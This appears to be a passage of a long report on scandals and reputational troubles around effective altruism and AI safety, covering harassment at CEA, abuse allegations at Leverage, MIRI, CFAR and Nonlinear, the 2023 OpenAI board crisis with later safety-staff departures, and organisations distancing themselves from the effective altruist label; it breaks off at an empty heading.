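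Fran made a formal complaint in August 2025. CEA's own lawyers conducted the interviews, and an outside lawyer concluded in October that Riley's conduct was harassment. Fran asked CEA to bar him temporarily from its retreats and from the conferences she organised. CEA instead ordered the two to have no contact, announced training for managers and promised to update its policies. Fran and Riley would continue to work in the same office. Staff suggested separate walking routes and assigned mealtimes, and Fran resigned.

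After resigning, she appealed to the board, which appointed a second investigator. He found that the conduct was sexual harassment under Britain's Equality Act 2010 and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it, as the law requires. The first inquiry had applied only the general test for harassment. CEA's lawyers said this was because she had not specifically asked for the test for sexual harassment.

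Under the Act, unintended conduct can still be harassment if it has the effect of violating someone's dignity or creating a hostile or degrading environment for them. An investigator has to consider how the person affected saw the conduct, the circumstances, and whether it was reasonable for the conduct to have that effect. The second investigator saw no evidence that managers had recognised sexual harassment and ignored it, but he found it hard to understand why none of them had realised that such personal material was inappropriate.

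After the appeal, CEA began a process that led to Riley's resignation. It also hired an experienced HR manager and introduced a policy on personal relationships at work. Its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, sent Fran an apology that she considered sincere. She agreed not to bring legal claims in return for compensation. CEA paid for her lawyer and accepted a settlement with no confidentiality clause, which allowed her to publish her account in February 2026.

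Robinson apologised again in the comments. He explained that Riley had written the document to complain about a colleague's behaviour, and that staff had focused on handling that complaint confidentially and without retaliation. He wrote that they should have recognised the harmful material and investigated it without waiting for Fran to act. Fran answered that a document 11 people had was no longer a confidential complaint, and that she would never have known about it if a colleague had not broken ranks. She also asked why CEA had acted so differently after the appeal. The only changes she knew of were that she had announced her plan to write publicly and that a respected senior man had contacted Robinson on her behalf.

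One commenter defended CEA's managers, arguing that readers had not seen the document and that in full context it might have looked like a clumsy workplace complaint. Others replied that two outside reviews had found harassment. Several people called for CEA's leaders to resign.

Fran left her employer, but she wrote that she still liked effective altruism and was "still around". She had worked on conferences rather than AI safety research, so the field did not lose a researcher. It may have lost some help with recruitment, because respondents to the 2023 career survey named *EA Global*, the conference series she helped run, as one of the routes into AI safety. *Effective Altruism (and the adjacent communities) has a Sexism problem* is also by someone who criticises the movement but still uses the name "effective altruist".

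One commenter on Fran's post, who had run an effective altruism club in 2019, had stayed away from the movement for several years, partly because of sexism and partly because of FTX, but now planned to become much more involved. Fran wrote that many women had told her about harassment they had never reported to CEA's community health team. Another commenter claimed to know of similar or worse incidents elsewhere in effective altruism, AI safety and the rationalist community, and had planned to report them to CEA but no longer intended to after reading Fran's account.

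## Abuse of authority in rationalist groups and small AI safety organisations

Some people in these communities have accused their leaders of mistreatment that was not mainly sexual. They describe pressure to change how they thought, dependence on an employer for a home and friends, and fear of what would happen if they objected. The best-known complaints concern four organisations, which had very different connections to AI safety.

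| Organisation | What it did | Connection to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage Research | Studied psychology and other social sciences from 2011 to 2019, then changed its aims | Not an AI safety organisation, though members were free to work on AI |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Mathematical research on making advanced AI safe | AI safety research |
| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | Workshops on how to reason better | Held some events on AI and shared much of MIRI's social circle |
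| Nonlinear | Helped to start projects on existential risk | Supported the field |

Most of the events at the first three groups took place by 2019, and former staff began to describe them in detail in 2021, the year before FTX failed. Anyone who left because of these events did so before the later scandals became public.

### Leverage Research

The philosopher Geoff Anders founded Leverage because he thought the world's worst problems persisted mainly because people lacked insight into human behaviour. According to Laurenson's *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*, he raised $100,000 from Jaan Tallinn, later a major funder of AI safety, and hundreds of thousands from the investor Peter Thiel. The project grew to 45 collaborators, according to Leverage Research (2023). Many of them lived and worked in an apartment building in Oakland, where they practised techniques for examining their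 own minds. Few had any training in psychology. Recruiters warned candidates that the techniques' side effects seemed to include shaking, paranoia and severe depression.

James Dama, a physicist and close friend of Laurenson's, moved across the country in 2017 to join Leverage's start-up incubator. He sometimes heard screams and crying through the walls of his new room, and colleagues assured him this was normal for the psychology programme. The incubator soon fell apart, and he began working for the psychology programme full time.

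In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former researcher at Leverage Research, published an essay about her time there. She described symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder and a fear of "mental invasion". For months she had prayed for hours most nights to get rid of "demons" she thought she had caught from colleagues. The word had started as a metaphor for mental habits that people pass to each other without noticing, but many researchers came to take the occult seriously, according to *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Brennan, 2025). Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people with links to such groups.

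Curzi also wrote that trainers did intimate psychological work on people they lived with, or whose funding they helped to decide. She said Anders had asked her at least three times to sign an agreement about what she would disclose, and told her that everyone else had signed it. A commenter later spoke to another member who had refused to sign.

Former members disagree about how bad Leverage was. Its former head of operations defended it as a group of untrained people who had discovered a great deal about the mind. Another former employee did not recognise the organisation described in *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, an anonymous post that appeared shortly before Curzi's. Leverage acknowledged in 2022 that some of its research had harmed people psychologically and worsened the conflicts that preceded its break-up.

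Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, a former Leverage intern, thought that almost everything in Laurenson's history was literally true but that it stressed the wrong things. In remarks that appear in *Lydia Laurenson The Inside Story of Leverage Research*, he accused Leverage staff of lying to other organisations and trying to take over CEA. He also disliked how the article disparaged Curzi.

Almost all of Leverage's staff left in 2019, when Anders broke up the project. About a year later, a former visitor posting as anonymoose counted four people still at Leverage and about seven former members at Reserve, a cryptocurrency company that had started there. AI safety lost few workers in the break-up because few of the staff had been working on it. It had probably lost more when Leverage was recruiting. Nevin Freeman, for example, had been a visiting fellow at MIRI and was giving half his salary to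 people working on AI. After he met Anders, he gave the money to Leverage instead, and then joined it.

### MIRI and CFAR

Jessica Taylor turned down a higher-paid job offer from Google to join MIRI in 2015, after finishing a master's degree at Stanford. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021), she argued that most of what people condemned at Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR.

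By Taylor's account, the atmosphere changed in 2017, when their leaders came to expect human-level AI much sooner. MIRI became secretive, and researchers were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on, in case someone had to admit to a secret project. Instead, they were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could introduce people with similar projects. When Taylor wanted to publish an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, people discouraged her because they thought honest discussion among rationalists would make it arrive sooner. Someone in the community told her that if she expected AI to take longer, she must think she reasoned better than Eliezer Yudkowsky.

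Staff at both organisations also practised "debugging", conversations in which one person helps another find and fix faults in their thinking. Taylor writes that Anna Salamon, then head of CFAR, did much of it, and that people with more standing could call others defensive without accepting the same criticism. Taylor had also heard that CFAR mixed debugging with disputes that could end in someone leaving, whereas therapists usually avoid this conflict of roles by treating strangers.

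In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic breakdown after using psychedelic drugs to try to fix several psychological problems at once. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two more in a halfway house, and was severely depressed for months. While ill, she believed she had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers. She thought the belief was unsurprising after a year among people who seriously considered whether a blog post could destroy the world. She knew of at least three other people in the immediate social circle who had entered psychiatric institutions.

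The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that Taylor had blamed the wrong people. He thought most, and perhaps all, of those who became ill had been involved with one of two breakaway circles hostile to MIRI and CFAR. He said one of these circles had encouraged Taylor and others to distrust ordinary society and take psychedelics, but admitted he did not have hard evidence for every point. Taylor answered in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021) that he had exaggerated what her friends believed. One commenter claimed that at least four people who had worked with the two organisations and ignored that circle's ideas also had psychotic episodes. Another, who knew the organisation from the inside, said they had no idea who these people could be.

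Colleagues could confirm or deny that there was a rule against discussing research, but nobody can establish whether Taylor would have become ill in another job. She had stopped sleeping, was taking psychedelics and was frightened of the people around her, and any of these could have contributed.

Taylor left MIRI in 2017. She left a social circle as well as an employer, but she continued to work on AI, and later worked on AI forecasting, the subject she had been afraid to blog about. In 2025 Brennan still described her as an AI researcher. Taylor wrote that she did some of her best research at MIRI and did not regret choosing it over Google or a university.

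### Nonlinear

Nonlinear is a much smaller organisation that its co-founder Emerson Spartz describes as an incubator for work on existential risk. Complaints about how it treated staff circulated for months before anyone published a full account. In March 2023 a commenter on the EA Forum objected that Nonlinear was still recruiting effective altruists and controlling large sums of money. Someone replied that several people were looking into it but no governing body could force Nonlinear to do anything.

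Ben Pace of Lightcone was one of the people looking into Nonlinear. Kat Woods and Drew Spartz of Nonlinear had once applied to visit Lightcone's Berkeley offices. In September 2023 Pace published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, which drew on the accounts of two former employees he called Alice and Chloe.

Many of the disputes were about daily life. Alice said Nonlinear had refused to get her food when she was ill, which pushed her to give up veganism, and that she had been unable to live apart from the founders. Nonlinear denied both claims. It said the founders had spent days finding food for her while they were ill or injured themselves, and that Woods had offered to cook vegan food they had in the house. It also said Alice had spread a false rumour that it did not pay her.

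Nonlinear said within days that it disputed at least 85 of the post's claims, and published a long reply that December. Chloe gave her own account of working there and what followed. Pace said on 15 September that he had finished his investigation and did not intend to take it further.

Joel Becker, who had also spoken to both women, wrote that Pace had reported their accounts faithfully wherever he could compare them. This is evidence that Pace did not distort what the women said, though they could still have been mistaken. One reader who saw Nonlinear's evidence about the food began to think Woods might be right that Alice was prone to serious misunderstandings, but did not think this justified threatening her or Pace. A defender of Nonlinear complained of a different power imbalance, because Pace helped run the website where he published his accusations.

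Even by Nonlinear's account, an employee who was ill depended on her bosses for meals. They may have looked after her well, but she would have found it harder to argue with them about pay that week than an employee who lived and ate elsewhere.

Because Alice and Chloe are pseudonyms, outsiders cannot use career records to check whether either woman still works on existential risk.

### Why people found it hard to object or leave

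Taylor and Curzi had both worked for people who believed they had a plan to save the world. Such a belief can make any personal sacrifice look small. Suppose a group persuades a recruit that her help raises humanity's chance of survival by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that is worth 8,000 lives on average, and unpaid overtime or a humiliating conversation seems trivial by comparison. The arithmetic is correct, but the one-in-a-million estimate comes only from the group, which benefits if she believes it.

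The belief does not always do harm. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He told Brennan that he got himself out of bed by thinking that the future depended on his learning to program. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety. Brennan thinks Blume fared better than people in the groups that went wrong because his housemates helped him learn ordinary skills. Those groups spent much of their time on tense conversations about each other's psychology, some lasting ten hours, and had no outside test of whether they were achieving anything. Even within Leverage, the teams with practical goals, such as the one that built the cryptocurrency, worked better than the ones that debugged each other all day.

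Housing made it harder to leave. Leverage provided its researchers with meals and transport and handled their mail, and they mostly dated and made friends within the group. Some former researchers were helpless when they had to manage alone. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many former members of such groups, told Brennan that people can have very different experiences of the same organisation, depending on whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave. An employee without savings or somewhere else to stay may agree to an unreasonable request that a more secure colleague could refuse, and her employer may sincerely believe that she was happy to agree.

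People also feared for their reputations. Taylor worried that colleagues would call her crazy, and noticed them saying it about a friend who criticised effective altruism. Anonymoose first wrote about Leverage under a pseudonym to avoid losing friends who were more involved. When he began commenting under his own name in 2021, he immediately got an email telling him that Anders had already guessed who he was, as he recounts in *Zoe Curzi’s Experience with Leverage Research*.

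Outside criticism could make members more dependent on their group. Leverage researchers had to defend or apologise for their employer at rationalist parties, so they went to fewer parties and lost touch with people who might have helped them leave. Brennan advises friends of people in such groups to stay in contact and talk about ordinary things.

Secrecy made it hard for people to compare experiences. Leverage's teams hid their research from each other, so the healthier teams could not see what was happening in the others. MIRI had a secrecy rule because it feared that its ideas could speed up dangerous AI, but the rule would also have kept an unhappy researcher from learning much about her colleagues' work.

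The people most exposed to these pressures often had no career in AI safety. Brennan describes people who believed that AI might soon kill everyone but lacked the skills or the mental health to work on the problem. Some were repeatedly rejected or drifted between small grants and badly run non-profits, and others joined a group that promised to fix them. Brennan wants rationalists to be honest with newcomers about their chances of getting a job in AI safety, and to stop treating people who don't have one as though their lives were pointless.

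A few people broke with MIRI and CFAR and became violent. The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists who followed a blogger called Ziz, regarded both organisations as corrupt. In 2019 several of them protested in masks at a CFAR event. Camp administrators called the police, who arrested them. As of August 2025, Brennan linked the group to six violent deaths. Brennan blames an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, which the Zizians took to mean that they should always escalate when threatened. One of the dead was Curtis Lind, the main witness in a criminal case against several members. The man arrested over his killing seems to have had little contact with Ziz beyond reading her blog. The group has no known former members who could explain how it worked, and its crimes are very weak evidence about the many people who left MIRI or CFAR for other jobs.

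### Were these organisations worse than others?

Small organisations of every kind produce stories like these. A founder may manage the staff, handle personnel matters and have the final say on complaints, with nobody above them who can step in. Taylor herself objected to calling Leverage a cult, because she thought that ordinary companies often traumatise their staff and that San Francisco start-ups regularly develop the same habits. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional", and unusual disputes, such as those about demons, do get more attention than disputes about overtime.

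The number of known cases does not show whether abuse is more common in these groups than in start-ups and charities of the same size, because nobody knows the true rate for either. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen rationalist groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless. A commenter on Curzi's essay estimated in 2021 that there were about 50 small effective altruist and rationalist groups. If each had a 2% chance of a serious case of mistreatment in any year, there would be ten cases in a decade on average.

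Like the women who spoke to TIME, the people who publish accounts are a self-selected sample. Someone whose time at MIRI was uneventful has little reason to write a long account of it. Becker pointed out that Pace's method was also selective, since it left out both good experiences at Nonlinear and bad ones for which the evidence was weaker.

Comparisons by people who knew several organisations are more useful, but few exist. Anonymoose, who had visited MIRI, CFAR, CEA and several start-ups, scored them on how far they distorted people's sense of reality. He gave Leverage about 9 and none of the others more than 7. A former employee of both MIRI and CFAR, who had not much enjoyed either job, was confident that Leverage had done more widespread harm, and of a different kind. If they are right, being small and intense cannot fully explain what happened at Leverage, because MIRI and CFAR were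 also small and intense.

Staff records would be less prone to selection bias than essays. In the discussion of Curzi's post, one reader offered to write out the employment history of MIRI, CFAR and CEA, which he thought would take an hour or two. A former CFAR employee supplied part of it from memory. Six people worked there full time in October 2015, and four of them had left by October 2018, a loss of roughly 30% a year. Another commenter blamed burnout for the high turnover, but the list doesn't include people's reasons for leaving or their next jobs.

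## The OpenAI board crisis and the safety staff who later left

OpenAI was a much larger employer than MIRI or CFAR, with about 770 staff in November 2023. A non-profit board controlled it, and the directors owed their duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but agreed within days to take him back. Many investors and founders blamed effective altruism for the dismissal, while some of OpenAI's safety researchers were more troubled by his return.

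### From the dismissal to the return

Four of OpenAI's six board members removed the other two, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. According to O'Brien (2023), the board announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with it but gave no examples.

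McCauley later testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning staff to tell them there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). More than 700 employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return, and staff threatened to leave en masse. Even Sutskever signed the letter, later explaining that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

The letter is weak evidence of how much employees trusted Altman. They had money at stake, because the dismissal had derailed a planned sale of their shares at an $86 billion valuation. Obsolete's *End of an Era* mentions at least one signer who had second thoughts as more information came out. Miles Brundage, who led a team that worked on preparing for advanced AI, was among the first to sign and left within a year.

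On 21 November OpenAI decided to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and only D'Angelo stayed. The company announced that the new board had given Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, a non-voting observer seat and had promised an independent review.

### Why people blamed effective altruism

Two of the four directors had ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and written for the EA Forum, and McCauley had sat on the board of Effective Ventures. Yet before the dismissal OpenAI had told the news site VentureBeat that "none of our board members are effective altruists", a claim that Gizmodo's *‘Magic Intelligence in the Sky’* ridiculed. The claim might have been literally true if neither woman called herself an effective altruist. It shows that OpenAI already thought the association worth denying, a year after FTX failed and before the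 board had done anything controversial.

Semafor counted D'Angelo as a third director with deep ties to effective altruism. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle* found little to support this. D'Angelo had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Open Philanthropy, and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company. But nobody had mentioned D'Angelo on the EA Forum, where Toner's name appeared 87 times and McCauley's 24. Semafor also described Sutskever's views on AI as sympathetic to the movement. Obsolete replied that Alan Turing had also worried about superintelligent machines.

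Because the board had not explained itself, people speculated about its reasons. One popular theory was that a technical breakthrough had frightened the directors. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed their "religion of 'effective altruism'", Fortune (2023) reported. Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had just destroyed $80 billion of value ("decel" is a mocking word for someone who wants to slow AI down). Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, pointed out that FTX, led by Sam Bankman-Fried and linked to the movement through him, had collapsed the previous November. He thought the movement would very likely become even less popular.

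Armstrong's phrase treated effective altruism and AI safety as the same thing. A safety researcher who had never attended an effective altruism event could face the same hostility, and one who dropped the effective altruist label would escape only part of it. In August 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, were still pointing to the effective altruist ties of groups behind such laws. By 2026 the attacks had reached national politics.

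It is less clear how many people changed their behaviour because of the backlash. Few respondents to Rethink Priorities' follow-up survey named the OpenAI crisis as a very important reason for dissatisfaction, but the survey did not reach engineers outside the movement who might have read Khosla's remark and decided to stay away from it.

### What reviews and testimony show about the cause

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which examined 30,000 documents, according to Fortune (2024). The firm concluded that the directors dismissed Altman because they and Altman had lost trust in each other, not because of worries about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the directors had acted within their powers but hastily, without a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. It also concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", according to OpenAI's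 summary.

In her first long interview about the affair, in May 2024, Toner also rejected the theory about a technical breakthrough. According to Fortune (2024), she said Altman had repeatedly been dishonest.

Sutskever gave a fuller account under oath in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In the testimony, posted online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he described a 52-page memo that the independent directors had asked him to prepare. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but had to wait until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. He hid the memo from Altman, who he feared would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

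Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever said he did not check her stories with the other people involved because it didn't occur to him. He had since learned to treat second-hand knowledge as a reason to investigate further. He thought the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

This account fits poorly with the theory that effective altruists plotted against Altman. Sutskever had not often been in contact with Toner or McCauley that year. He remembered an article Toner published in October 2023 as praising Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, and he had at one point supported removing her from the board. Murati also criticised Altman, testifying that he told one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

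Other parts of Sutskever's testimony offer more support to the movement's critics. After the dismissal, executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, an outcome they considered contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that allowing the destruction would be consistent with the mission. He also described talks that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and remembered Toner as the director most in favour. OpenAI's lawyer asked him about the family ties between Anthropic's founders and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy.

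Toner denied arranging the call with Anthropic and disputed that the other directors had supported a merger, according to Marketing AI Institute. Even if Sutskever remembered correctly, both conversations came after the vote, so they are poor evidence of what caused the crisis. They may show how much some directors were prepared to risk once it had begun.

Musk's case went to trial in the spring of 2026. Toner testified that there had been "no one single cause", but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman told the jury he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). The verdict did not settle which of them was right, because the jury found only that Musk had sued too late and did not reach his allegations (The Decoder, 2026).

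Safety still came into the dispute, because Sutskever's memo accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go through the company's internal safety board. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released the model without a review, but Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the review had happened. Toner's and McCauley's beliefs about AI may have made them readier to act, since a director who thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic has more reason to worry about a chief executive she cannot believe. McCauley testified that the stakes were about to get much higher. But the complaint was about honesty, and it came to them from a colleague who was not known as an effective altruist.

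### Why safety staff lost confidence

Some safety researchers had relied on the board to restrain the company if commercial pressure grew. The crisis showed them that investors and employees could reverse the board's most important decision in less than a week.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance, resigned in April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the removal of three safety-focused directors had "sort of sealed the deal". He felt that Altman and Brockman had been consolidating power since then, and that the company was increasingly sidelining people who thought mainly about the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He also described a chilling effect on staff who wanted to publish research about those dangers. But he had been thinking of leaving before the crisis, and later wished he had done so.

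Rosie Campbell, who worked on Brundage's team, testified in 2026 that she had worried about the new directors having less safety experience than the old ones. She still stayed for about another year, then left after OpenAI dissolved her team and she could not find an opening elsewhere in the company for the work she wanted to do.

The best-known resignations came in May 2024, when Sutskever and Jan Leike left within hours of each other. They had jointly led the "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that month that such departures were a bad sign for OpenAI's attempt to govern itself (Kachwala, 2024, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*). The new board replied that it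 agreed that AI needed effective regulation, and OpenAI set up a safety committee led by directors.

Leike complained about how the company ran its research, and he might have done so even if the board had not dismissed Altman. Testing was one cause of friction. Fortune (2024) reported that staff had only nine days to check the safety of GPT-4o before its release.

### Where they went

The table covers seven people whose departures drew public attention.

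| Person | Left in 2024 | Reason | Next work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April | OpenAI was not ready for AGI and was sidelining safety staff | Forecasting AI's development, including *AI 2027* |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | By May | Reportedly dismissed for leaking information | Essays on advanced AI, then an investment fund |
| Ilya Sutskever | May | A "big new vision" that suited a new company | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
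| Jan Leike | May | Products had come before safety | Alignment research at Anthropic |
| John Schulman | August | Wanted to focus on alignment and do hands-on research | Anthropic, then the start-up Thinking Machines Lab |
| Miles Brundage | October | Wanted more independence and freedom to publish | Founded a non-profit on auditing AI companies |
| Rosie Campbell | End of the year | No suitable post after her team closed | Not reported in coverage of her testimony |

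Leike's case is the simplest, since he continued the same kind of research for a competitor. Kokotajlo and Brundage no longer worked at a leading AI company but kept working to reduce AI risks. William Saunders, another safety researcher who left early in 2024, was still active in AI policy that August, when he and Kokotajlo wrote to SB 1047's sponsor that OpenAI's complaints about the bill did "not seem in good faith".

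Sutskever is harder to classify. His company has "safe" in its name, but when a lawyer asked about its purpose, he said it was "to do a new and different kind of research", which may or may not be AI safety work. His stated reason for leaving may also be incomplete. He had wanted Altman dismissed and lost his board seat over it, yet when he testified he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

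Aschenbrenner comes closest to leaving the field, because running an investment fund is not AI safety work. But OpenAI reportedly dismissed him, so his case is weak evidence of researchers giving up in disappointment. Schulman's later move to a general AI company could also count as a step away from safety work, though he had first gone to Anthropic to focus on alignment.

Anthropic's place in the table fits poorly with the idea that the backlash drove these people away. Critics had accused OpenAI's directors of favouring Anthropic, and Anthropic's leaders had long-standing personal ties to effective altruism's largest funder, so someone who wanted to escape any association with effective altruism would have had safer choices.

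All seven had public reputations, which made their careers easier to track and probably helped them find new jobs. Goldman names seven other safety researchers who left that year but doesn't give their next jobs, and some may have left the field.

### Was it really half the safety staff?

Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained in August 2024. By his count, about 14 people, or 47%, had left. Obsolete later wrote that more than half had left, which overstates his estimate.

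Published names support the number of departures. Goldman lists Kokotajlo, Sutskever, Leike, Schulman and the seven others. Saunders and Aschenbrenner, whose earlier exits Fortune (2024) reported, bring the total to 13. The match is only rough because Kokotajlo may not have counted all 13 as AGI safety staff.

The starting figure of 30 is harder to check. Kokotajlo gave it from memory, and OpenAI defended its safety record in its reply to Goldman but didn't offer a different number. The total depends on who counts as working on AGI safety, as opposed to the safety of current products. His estimate also follows one group over time, so it leaves out anyone OpenAI hired to replace those who left.

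OpenAI grew quickly in the same period, reaching about 1,700 employees by October 2024. If Kokotajlo's figures are right, his group fell from about 4% of the staff to about 1%. That helps explain why those who remained could feel outnumbered, even though some had moved to other teams and were doing similar work.

The estimate counts departures from OpenAI rather than from AI safety as a whole. If all 14 had gone to Anthropic, the field would have had as many people as before, while OpenAI lost nearly half of a specialised group. But OpenAI was building some of the most capable models, and fewer safety staff would have been able to test them before the company shared them with outsiders. Kokotajlo thought the views of those who stayed were also at risk, because majority opinion and incentives at a company shape what seems reasonable to people there.

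### Did the crisis make anyone give up AI safety?

No one is known to have said publicly that the board crisis made them leave AI safety or decide against entering it. Kokotajlo comes closest to blaming the crisis for his departure from OpenAI, but he kept working on AI risk. Toner stayed in AI policy at Georgetown, where she became interim head of her research centre.

Kokotajlo's count would not include an OpenAI product engineer who considered moving into safety research but decided against it after seeing how the company treated its safety researchers.

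## Dropping the effective altruist name while staying in AI safety

Most of the best-known safety researchers who left OpenAI kept working on AI risk at other employers. Many more people had already taken the smaller step of dropping the effective altruist name. In Rethink Priorities' follow-up survey, 31% of respondents had stopped saying "EA" while still promoting the movement's projects or ideas. Because those respondents are anonymous, the public argument about dropping the name has focused on a few prominent people and organisations, above all the AI company Anthropic.

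### Anthropic's answer to Wired

In March 2025 Wired asked Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, about effective altruism. She said she was no expert on it and didn't "identify with that terminology", and that her impression was that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who helps write the principles behind Anthropic's Claude models, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

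A pseudonymous writer criticized Anthropic on the EA Forum in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a title that echoes the OpenAI board's complaint about Sam Altman. The writer did not mind the Amodeis declining to call themselves effective altruists, but thought it dishonest to suggest that the company had no strong ties to the movement. The post listed many such ties, some much older than others.

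| Tie to effective altruism | Date |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Askell were the 43rd and 67th people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge | More than ten years earlier |
| Dario Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell, which recommends charities | More than ten years earlier |
| Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried invested in Anthropic | The company's early years |
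| Anthropic's co-founders promised to give away 80% of their shares in it | Still in force in 2025 |
| The trust that can exercise significant control over Anthropic included the head of CEA, a former managing director of GiveWell, and the head of a charity GiveWell had long supported | March 2025 |
| Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined the staff | January 2025 |

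One defender thought Amodei and Askell had answered honestly, because they were talking about a social community they did not belong to. The defender argued that the pledges dated from a time when effective altruism was very different, and that another early signatory had since disowned the movement. The defender also argued that money from GiveWell does not make a charity part of effective altruism, just as Catholic donors do not make a charity Catholic. The disputed quotations came to 44 words, in an article that itself described some of the links. The post's writer replied that a reader who knew nothing about Anthropic would picture a company like Google, where someone might happen to meet an effective altruist in the cafeteria.

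An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist, and knew many colleagues who did too, joined the discussion. The employee considered the company far closer to the movement than almost any other large firm, but far less close than the movement's own organisations. The employee thought the quotations were misleading on their own and would not have said them, but added that it is very hard to look good when a journalist is searching your past statements for hypocrisy.

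Another reader found the website for Amodei and Karnofsky's 2017 wedding, which described both of them as excited about effective altruism. Several people thought it was unfair to bring this up. Others thought that someone with so much influence over AI should expect it, especially when the page was directly relevant to what she had told a magazine. The page makes her claim to be no expert harder to believe, but it doesn't show that she ever called herself an effective altruist. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, notes that neither Amodei has identified as one. If so, they had no effective altruist name to drop. They played down their ties to the movement, which is different from disaffiliation and easier to criticise.

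Daniela Amodei later gave TIME a milder answer, comparing herself to people who overlap with a political ideology without having a political affiliation. *anormative's quick takes* called this a notable change from what she had told Wired. One reader replied that her position was the same and only the public relations had improved. Another suspected that she could not keep giving her earlier answer because so many people had laughed at the Wired interview. Dario Amodei has also insisted to interviewers that he is not a member of the effective altruism movement, according to *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

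Neither these denials nor Askell's remark led anyone to leave AI safety. Askell may not have wanted to distance herself personally from effective altruism. One commenter pointed out that her website still prominently mentioned the giving pledge, and that her doctoral thesis was on infinities in ethics, a subject popular with effective altruists.

### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) announced that its mission would stay the same and that it wanted to help more donors increase their impact.

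For most of its history, Open Philanthropy had mainly given away the money of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. By 2025 it also ran funds with other donors, including one against lead poisoning that had raised more than $125 million from a dozen partners. Many outsiders still thought it worked only for Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Staff had also met journalists who mistook them for OpenAI staff and applicants who mistook them for Open Society Foundations staff, according to a staff member's EA Forum post, *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*.

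The word "Open" had also stopped fitting. In its early years the organisation published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and wrote frankly about the possible drawbacks of people it was hiring. It gave up that level of openness as it grew. Its leaders debated a new name in February 2025 and hired a naming agency, but were prepared to keep the old name if they didn't find a better one.

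Effective altruism does not appear among these reasons. On the forum, the staff member asked whether the relationship with the movement would change and answered, "Nope". The organisation would keep funding CEA and similar groups. The team that had built up the workforce for catastrophic risks kept its members and projects, although its work now fell under two funds.

Coefficient Giving has kept spending on AI safety too. Kairos, which runs projects to bring people into the field, has since announced $50 million in funding from it over two years. The announcement appears in a notice beside the forum post *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3*.

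The funder publicly reaffirmed its tie to effective altruism on the day it changed its name, and the old name had not mentioned effective altruism either. Both facts count against the suspicion that the change was meant to escape the movement's reputation. The change may still have made the funder's history a little harder to follow. Older articles refer to grants from before November 2025 under the old name, and the new website shows a selection of featured grants for each fund instead of one central database.

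### The exchange on Neel Nanda's forum page

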